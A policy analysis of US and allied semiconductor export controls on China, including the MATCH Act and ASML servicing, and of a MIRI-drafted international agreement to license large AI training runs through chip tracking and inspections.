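The original text of the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would restrict certain machines anywhere in China, including every immersion DUV machine, whatever its precision, and tools for making the vertical channels in stacked memory. It would also restrict almost anything under US jurisdiction that goes to advanced Chinese chip factories, including all those of SMIC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Factories in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt.

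Lawmakers later dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. In June the bill's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, proposed a revised version for the annual defense bill, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would work as follows:

1. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, US officials list the machines and Chinese factories that need controls.
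2. Meanwhile, they ask allied governments to adopt controls with the same practical effect.
3. After 240 days, they either certify that every ally has done so or name those that haven't. The Commerce Department can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
4. For exports from the named countries, Commerce must impose US controls itself.
5. If an ally later adopts matching controls, the US can lift its own, but it must restore them if the ally weakens its rules.

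The original bill gave allies only 150 days, with a possible extension of 90, so the longest possible wait has grown from 240 days to 300. At its usual pace, ASML could deliver around 100 immersion DUV machines in 300 days, though not all of them would go to China.

Eastland reports that the version cleared for the defense bill in December also starts with negotiations, then directs the administration to impose controls on foreign companies. The Dutch government is preparing for the bill to pass, although Sjoerdsma has told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

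### Servicing machines already in China

Limits on new sales come late because CXMT and YMTC have already bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and more than 300 ASML machines already operate in China. But the machines need regular maintenance, and without ASML's help, the share of working chips from Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. A government that controls servicing can therefore affect machines it has already allowed to be exported, which is rarely possible with AI chips.

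The original bill required a license for any servicing at the restricted factories, including software updates and remote advice, and told officials to deny those licenses, which amounted to a ban. Eastland reports that the December version keeps the license requirement but drops the ban.

How much this helps ASML depends on how officials review applications. Baumgartner's June text no longer requires them to deny servicing licenses, but they must certify that they review such applications "under the same standard." That could mean the standard for new machines, which is a presumption of denial, or only that American and allied officials must use the same standard as each other.

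Sjoerdsma rejected the softened bill on December 4, saying that the Dutch position had not changed and that Congress should withdraw it. The Chinese news site Guancha's *荷兰罕见硬气：希望美方撤回* (2026) reports his remarks and an estimate by JPMorgan analysts that the restrictions would cut ASML's 2028 revenue to about 10% below previous forecasts. ASML's finance chief had earlier warned that a full servicing ban could cost 14% to 15% of revenue, IO+ reports. That would be nearly €5 billion based on 2025 sales. ASML's service business in China is usually put at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so the figure probably includes lost machine sales.

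### Whether compulsion would work

Supporters of the bill argue that unequal controls hurt American toolmakers without stopping China, because Dutch and Japanese competitors can make the sales instead. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, describes the bill as closing this "allied gap."

As written, the June text would be hard for a foreign company to escape. It covers foreign machines with any controlled American content, and any machine that contains a chip presumed to be made with American technology. CSIS notes that a similar rule from December 2024 effectively treats every chip in the world as American. To avoid the rule, ASML would have to replace ordinary electronics as well as obvious American parts.

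American officials also have a more practical form of pressure. ASML makes its machines' light sources in San Diego, and Commerce could restrict their use in machines for China. ASML would probably need years to build that capacity elsewhere. Nikon is less vulnerable because the Japanese company Gigaphoton makes similar light sources.

Over a longer period, suppliers might remove American parts to regain control of their sales. A European satellite manufacturer tried this after the United States put commercial satellites under its arms export rules in 1999. It advertised a model without restricted American parts and sold it for launch on Chinese rockets, but some of the parts turned out to be American, and the manufacturer gave up the product. The attempt shows that removing every American part is difficult, but also that customers will pay for a supplier whose sales Washington can't block.

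Even if ASML succeeded, the United States would keep much of its power over AI chips. TSMC also depends on American machines for etching, deposition and inspection, so US law would still cover TSMC's chips.

A more immediate risk is that European governments stop cooperating. EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed," according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. France's trade minister said all EU instruments remained available. Sjoerdsma has said that if the bill passes, the Netherlands will have to find a way to stop it from being applied.

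ASML could also face penalties in China for obeying other countries' extraterritorial laws. A recent Chinese decree provides for a list of foreign organizations and people that help apply such laws, according to *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026). IO+ adds that Chinese engineers might respond to a servicing cutoff by taking machines apart and copying them.

Compulsion would probably work for several years, because ASML can't quickly replace its American operations. It seems much less suited to a regime that must last decades, because each use gives suppliers and their governments another reason to prepare for the next one.

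### What one defecting supplier can do

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee that had no founding treaty. Members agreed on a common list of controlled goods, and each country enforced it domestically.

In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian company, supplied the computerized controls. The sellers told officials the machines were simpler models, and the deal stayed hidden until an employee of a trading company reported it in 1985. Congress later banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. Historians disagree about how much the machines helped, because Soviet submarines were already becoming quieter.

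Four machines mattered because a navy needs few propellers, but a large chip factory needs dozens of lithography machines and years of servicing. One dishonest dealer would therefore do less damage to today's controls, while a government that stopped cooperating would do much more. If the Netherlands stopped requiring licenses and the US could not compel ASML, China could buy immersion machines by the hundred. Japan's cooperation also matters because Nikon sells immersion machines, but only the Netherlands could supply EUV machines.

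### The H20 reversal

Allies are also more likely to accept losses if the United States keeps to its own rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that countries such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a stable American position to follow, and that recent policy has been erratic. US policy on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall just under the 2023 limits, is a good example.

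In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant licenses, and in August it approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. That arrangement raised legal doubts about charging for exports, which the later import duty on H200s seems designed to avoid.

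By then China was discouraging purchases. Its regulators raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In September the Chinese market regulator said Nvidia had violated the terms of a 2020 antitrust approval. One of those terms entitles Chinese customers to buy a year's supply of Nvidia's chips, which could conflict with American controls.

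Beijing may have wanted to protect demand for Huawei's chips. The Congressional Research Service suggests Beijing may also have been pressing for more advanced chips and looser controls on HBM. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200. China's reluctance may not have caused that decision but doesn't seem to have hurt China.

The reversal weakens Washington's case to the Dutch. IO+ reports that critics of the MATCH Act contrast the restrictions on ASML with Nvidia's permission to sell advanced chips in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The administration had not taken a public position on the bill by mid-July 2026, according to *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

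### China's own chokepoints

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets in cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. Its government has used that position, along with its control of other minerals, to answer American measures:

| Date | Chinese action | What preceded or followed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 3, 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | The US had announced new chip controls the day before |
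| April 4, 2025 | Required export licenses for seven rare earths and related magnets | President Trump had announced large tariffs |
| October 9, 2025 | Extended its rare earth controls to some goods made abroad | BIS had extended its own controls to affiliates of listed companies |
| November 7, 2025 | Suspended the October controls until November 10, 2026 | The US suspended its affiliates rule three days later |

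The April controls disrupted supply within weeks. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it was short of magnets.

The United States had begun requiring licenses to sell chip design software to China, but dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the renewed H20 sales to the magnet talks.

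China's October rule resembled the foreign direct product rule. It would have required a Chinese license for some foreign goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Chinese officials would have reviewed uses in advanced chipmaking case by case, so China could have pressured the same factories that American controls depend on.

China's chokepoint in rare earths acts faster than the chokepoints in chipmaking. A carmaker can run out of magnets in weeks, while a foundry that can't buy new lithography machines loses only future output. That gives China a chance to force a concession before the American controls have much effect. But its chokepoint may not last as long as those in chipmaking, because other countries have rare earth ores and could build refineries in years, while EUV lithography took decades to develop.

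In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of restricted models but not access to them through websites or apps. Technology already public through open releases or papers is exempt. ChinaTalk adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

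These controls are probably a weaker means of retaliation than restrictions on rare earths, because American companies have strong models of their own. They might matter more to Chinese developers, who could need Beijing's permission to install a restricted model in a rented data center in Malaysia.

### Licenses as bargaining chips

The July 2025 exchange is the best evidence for treating export licenses as something to trade. The United States gave up a requirement that was only about two months old, and American manufacturers could get magnets again. A government can't win concessions with a control it will never lift. Some supporters of chip sales also argue that the sales keep Chinese companies reliant on American suppliers.

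But a successful trade also shows China that retaliation works. Former US officials cited by the Congressional Research Service objected to exchanging security decisions for trade concessions, and Washington had long refused to negotiate with China on those terms.

Washington's long-standing refusal to trade away its controls gave China less reason to threaten new restrictions whenever it wanted an American control removed. Trading controls also makes it harder to persuade an ally that one is essential to security, because Washington might exchange it for something else a few months later.

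Chatham House objects instead that both the Biden and Trump administrations overvalued chips, because developers can increasingly improve AI through better algorithms. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek. But CSIS notes that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800s, which were legal to sell to China until late 2023. Its success may reflect the loose 2022 limits as much as the declining importance of hardware.

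A license is better to offer in a trade if the government can take it back later. The United States could restrict design software again with some effect, because the software needs updates and support. An H20 chip would keep working in China even if the deal collapsed. Allowing the sale therefore gives up control of the chip permanently, which matters most to a government trying to prevent large unlicensed training runs.

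Permission to service lithography machines would be useful leverage in negotiations, because withdrawing it would affect factories that already exist. The softened MATCH Act could give the United States that leverage. But most of the lost business would be ASML's, and the Dutch government would have little reason to let the United States decide when to trade that business away.

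## Licensing under an international agreement

US controls are meant to keep chips from China, but they don't limit what American companies can train. Under an international agreement, American and Chinese developers would both need permission for large training runs, and each government would check on the other.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks the current race to build superhuman AI is likely to end in human extinction. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to sign. Barnett, one of the co-authors, uses the same design in *The Closing Window* to ask how governments could lose the ability to enforce the agreement.

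### What the draft would license

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

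The ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, which is a hundredth of the threshold in the 2023 US executive order and about a third of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Other proposals are much more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals, and the highest limits are a thousand times the lowest.

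Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Any group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would therefore have to be in a declared data center. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to find larger clusters and bring them into declared sites. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and running existing models would remain legal.

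### Why new chips are easier to track

Inspectors would follow each new chip from the memory and processor factories, through packaging and testing, to a declared data center. A factory whose output they couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips.

Supply chokepoints contribute most to enforcement under an international agreement. TSMC and Chinese companies such as SMIC and CXMT would have to open their records to inspectors. American export law has little power over a Chinese factory that uses Chinese machines, but a treaty that China signed could cover it.

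Barnett thinks new chips are easier to track than old ones because so few factories make them, and building another in secret would be extremely hard. Chips already sold are in many countries, and smuggled ones may have no reliable sales records. Governments that expect an agreement might also secretly stockpile chips before it takes effect.

Tracking production would at least turn the search for old chips into a one-time job. If every new chip goes to a declared site, the hidden stock can't grow, and it will shrink as chips fail.

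The chokepoints would still be politically awkward because most AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

Chipmaking machines would be harder still. Under the draft, the whole executive council, initially the United States and China, must consent before one is sold to another member country. China could therefore block ASML's sales to TSMC, and the United States could block ASML's sales to SMIC. The Dutch government already objects to the United States deciding where ASML may sell, and it would have to accept a Chinese veto as well.

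### Finding the chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten start from data in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The world's stock of AI chips has grown a lot since that count, so the number unaccounted for may now be higher.

Satellites can find large clusters but may miss small ones. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its small size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centers and found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container, with cooling units like those on many shops and offices.

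By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about four months, so a violator could break the limit with a cluster that satellites have little chance of finding. That wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected models to become dangerous with 2025 methods, but this safety margin has to cover everything inspectors miss.

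Inspectors would also have sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and buyback programs. Even a secret government project probably bought its chips from a company that kept records. Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit comes from one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Military sites are a separate problem because a government may refuse to let a rival inside, even if it has nothing to hide. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less foreign access at sensitive sites. It also provides for challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. However, the executive council must approve each inspection unanimously, so as written, the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building.

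### Seeing what the chips compute

An inspector who has found every chip still has to work out whether each is training a new model or running an existing one. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Those tests used cooperative data centers, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the work.

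Research on uncooperative operators is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current in an Nvidia H200, including some taken while the chip ran training hidden inside work declared as serving users. A real regime would have to cover millions of chips of many types.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data center's link to the outside world instead of monitoring each chip. Inspectors could compare this evidence with the operator's declarations, but the method does not address undeclared chips.

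Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Or they could require slow cables between chips, which would hinder training more than running a model, since training has usually needed far more communication between chips. If these checks are not convincing enough, the draft requires owners to switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. That would work, but the owners would lose all income from the chips during the shutdown.

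Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed, and suggests aiming for equipment that reveals tampering instead of tamper-proof equipment. This goal is more realistic, but it only helps if a government that finds tampering is willing to act.

### How fast the limit would have to fall

Better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. For the same training time:

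chips needed later = chips needed today ÷ (yearly improvement)^(years)

If the requirement drops threefold each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today will need 100,000 ÷ 3³, or about 3,700, in three years. Barnett cites estimates of the annual drop that range from threefold to 60-fold. The table includes threefold, tenfold and 60-fold drops.

| | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
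| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 100,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| After one year | 33,000 | 10,000 | 1,700 |
| After two years | 11,000 | 1,000 | 28 |
| After three years | 3,700 | 100 | less than 1 |
| Time until a run needs under 10,000 chips | about 2 years | 1 year | about 7 months |

The last row shows how long satellites would remain a good way to find such a cluster. Better chips also make a cluster easier to hide. If the 3,700 chips are H100s, about 1,100 of Nvidia's B300s could do the same work.

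The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes later stages and finds a rate of 16 to 60 times per year for 2023 to 2025. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher, replied that this was too high but 3 was too low, and suggested something like 10 to 30.

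Other methods don't settle the question. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 from the length of tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets a median of about 10, but its individual estimates run from 2 to 400, and the paper describes the method as unreliable. Ten is probably a better guess than either end of Barnett's range, though Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

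Algorithmic progress might also slow under an agreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 could have come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. If so, a ban on larger runs would also slow efficiency gains. The highest estimates of the rate of progress measure how efficiently developers can match a capability that someone else has already reached, sometimes by training on the leading model's answers. Under a ban, developers might not have a more advanced model to copy.

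Scher and colleagues don't rely on such a slowdown. Their draft agreement would restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips, and its technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency. But an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, so either the United States or China could block a lasting reduction.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the limit regularly and lower it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing power. That would keep the limit up to date, but it wouldn't help inspectors find the smaller clusters.

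### Splitting a run and copying a model

A limit on cluster size works best if developers have to train in one place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates training across many small, separate sites and concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed the draft's training limit even if every site was too small to require registration.

Rahman recommends limiting memory as well as computing power, as the draft's definition of a cluster does. He also recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and rewards or protection for whistleblowers. A large distributed project would have to buy many chips and pay people to run them, so it could leave a trail even if no single site looked suspicious. Governments could also lower the 16-chip limit, but they would then have to inspect many more small owners.

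A model that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so if someone trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch even very small clusters to prevent its use.

A licensing regime has to prevent the training run itself, because once a model exists, nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

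Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so an agreement could let people keep running them. AI systems have improved greatly since then. If some can now do useful AI research, letting people run them freely could undermine the limits on research, and inspectors would need to know what the models are doing.

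### The nuclear comparison

The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which criticizes restricting access to AI models, describes the system as centered on accounting for nuclear material. Cameras and seals support the accounts, and inspectors can make special visits if their information isn't good enough. A register of AI chips with inspections would work in much the same way.

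Compliance is harder to verify for chips than for missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only one of them, but inspectors could look for a physical difference in their warheads. There is no physical difference between an H100 running a permitted chatbot and one doing banned training.

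The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb also doesn't fall threefold every year. Inspectors have many times watched countries destroy chemical weapons factories, but they can't watch a country destroy every copy of a model.

The NPT has also survived some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea joined and then left. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so in their view an AI agreement can't allow even one such failure.

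Arms control between rivals may be a better precedent for the American and Chinese parts of the agreement. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces despite deep distrust. The treaties show that rivals can agree to inspections, but not that inspections would work for software.

### Power, surveillance and unwilling states

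Critics can object that the agreement would give the American and Chinese governments control over the world's most important technology, since every other member would need their approval for medium-sized training runs. Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence.

That reply is weaker than it looks. An earlier assessment, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), rated the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium under both an international halt and light regulation, and as high only under a US government project to win the race. Barnett and Scher do expect light regulation to be unstable, so the world might not stay at medium risk.

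The research limits would require surveillance of people as well as chips. Governments could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so fairly few people might need close monitoring. They argue that leaving research unrestricted would be more intrusive, because if efficiency kept improving, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to need monitoring. But tracking a few thousand people would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

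States that refuse to join are probably the most serious obstacle. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might take a couple of years.

The chokepoints give members some power over holdouts. Under the draft, members would by default deny sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members, but could buy chips freely themselves as long as they accepted monitoring. A country with no advanced chip industry would have a strong reason to join, but one that already had enough chips could refuse for years. The draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a dangerous project. Barnett accepts that this might mean military force, which leaders may be unwilling to use.

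Negotiating a treaty could take years, which would also give countries time to stockpile hardware. Chinese companies bought millions of memory stacks in the weeks before the December 2024 controls took effect. Barnett therefore wants governments to start now by locating existing chips, steering small buyers toward renting rather than owning chips, and keeping chipmaking machines out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. Each of these steps would be useful even if governments haven't decided whether they want an agreement.
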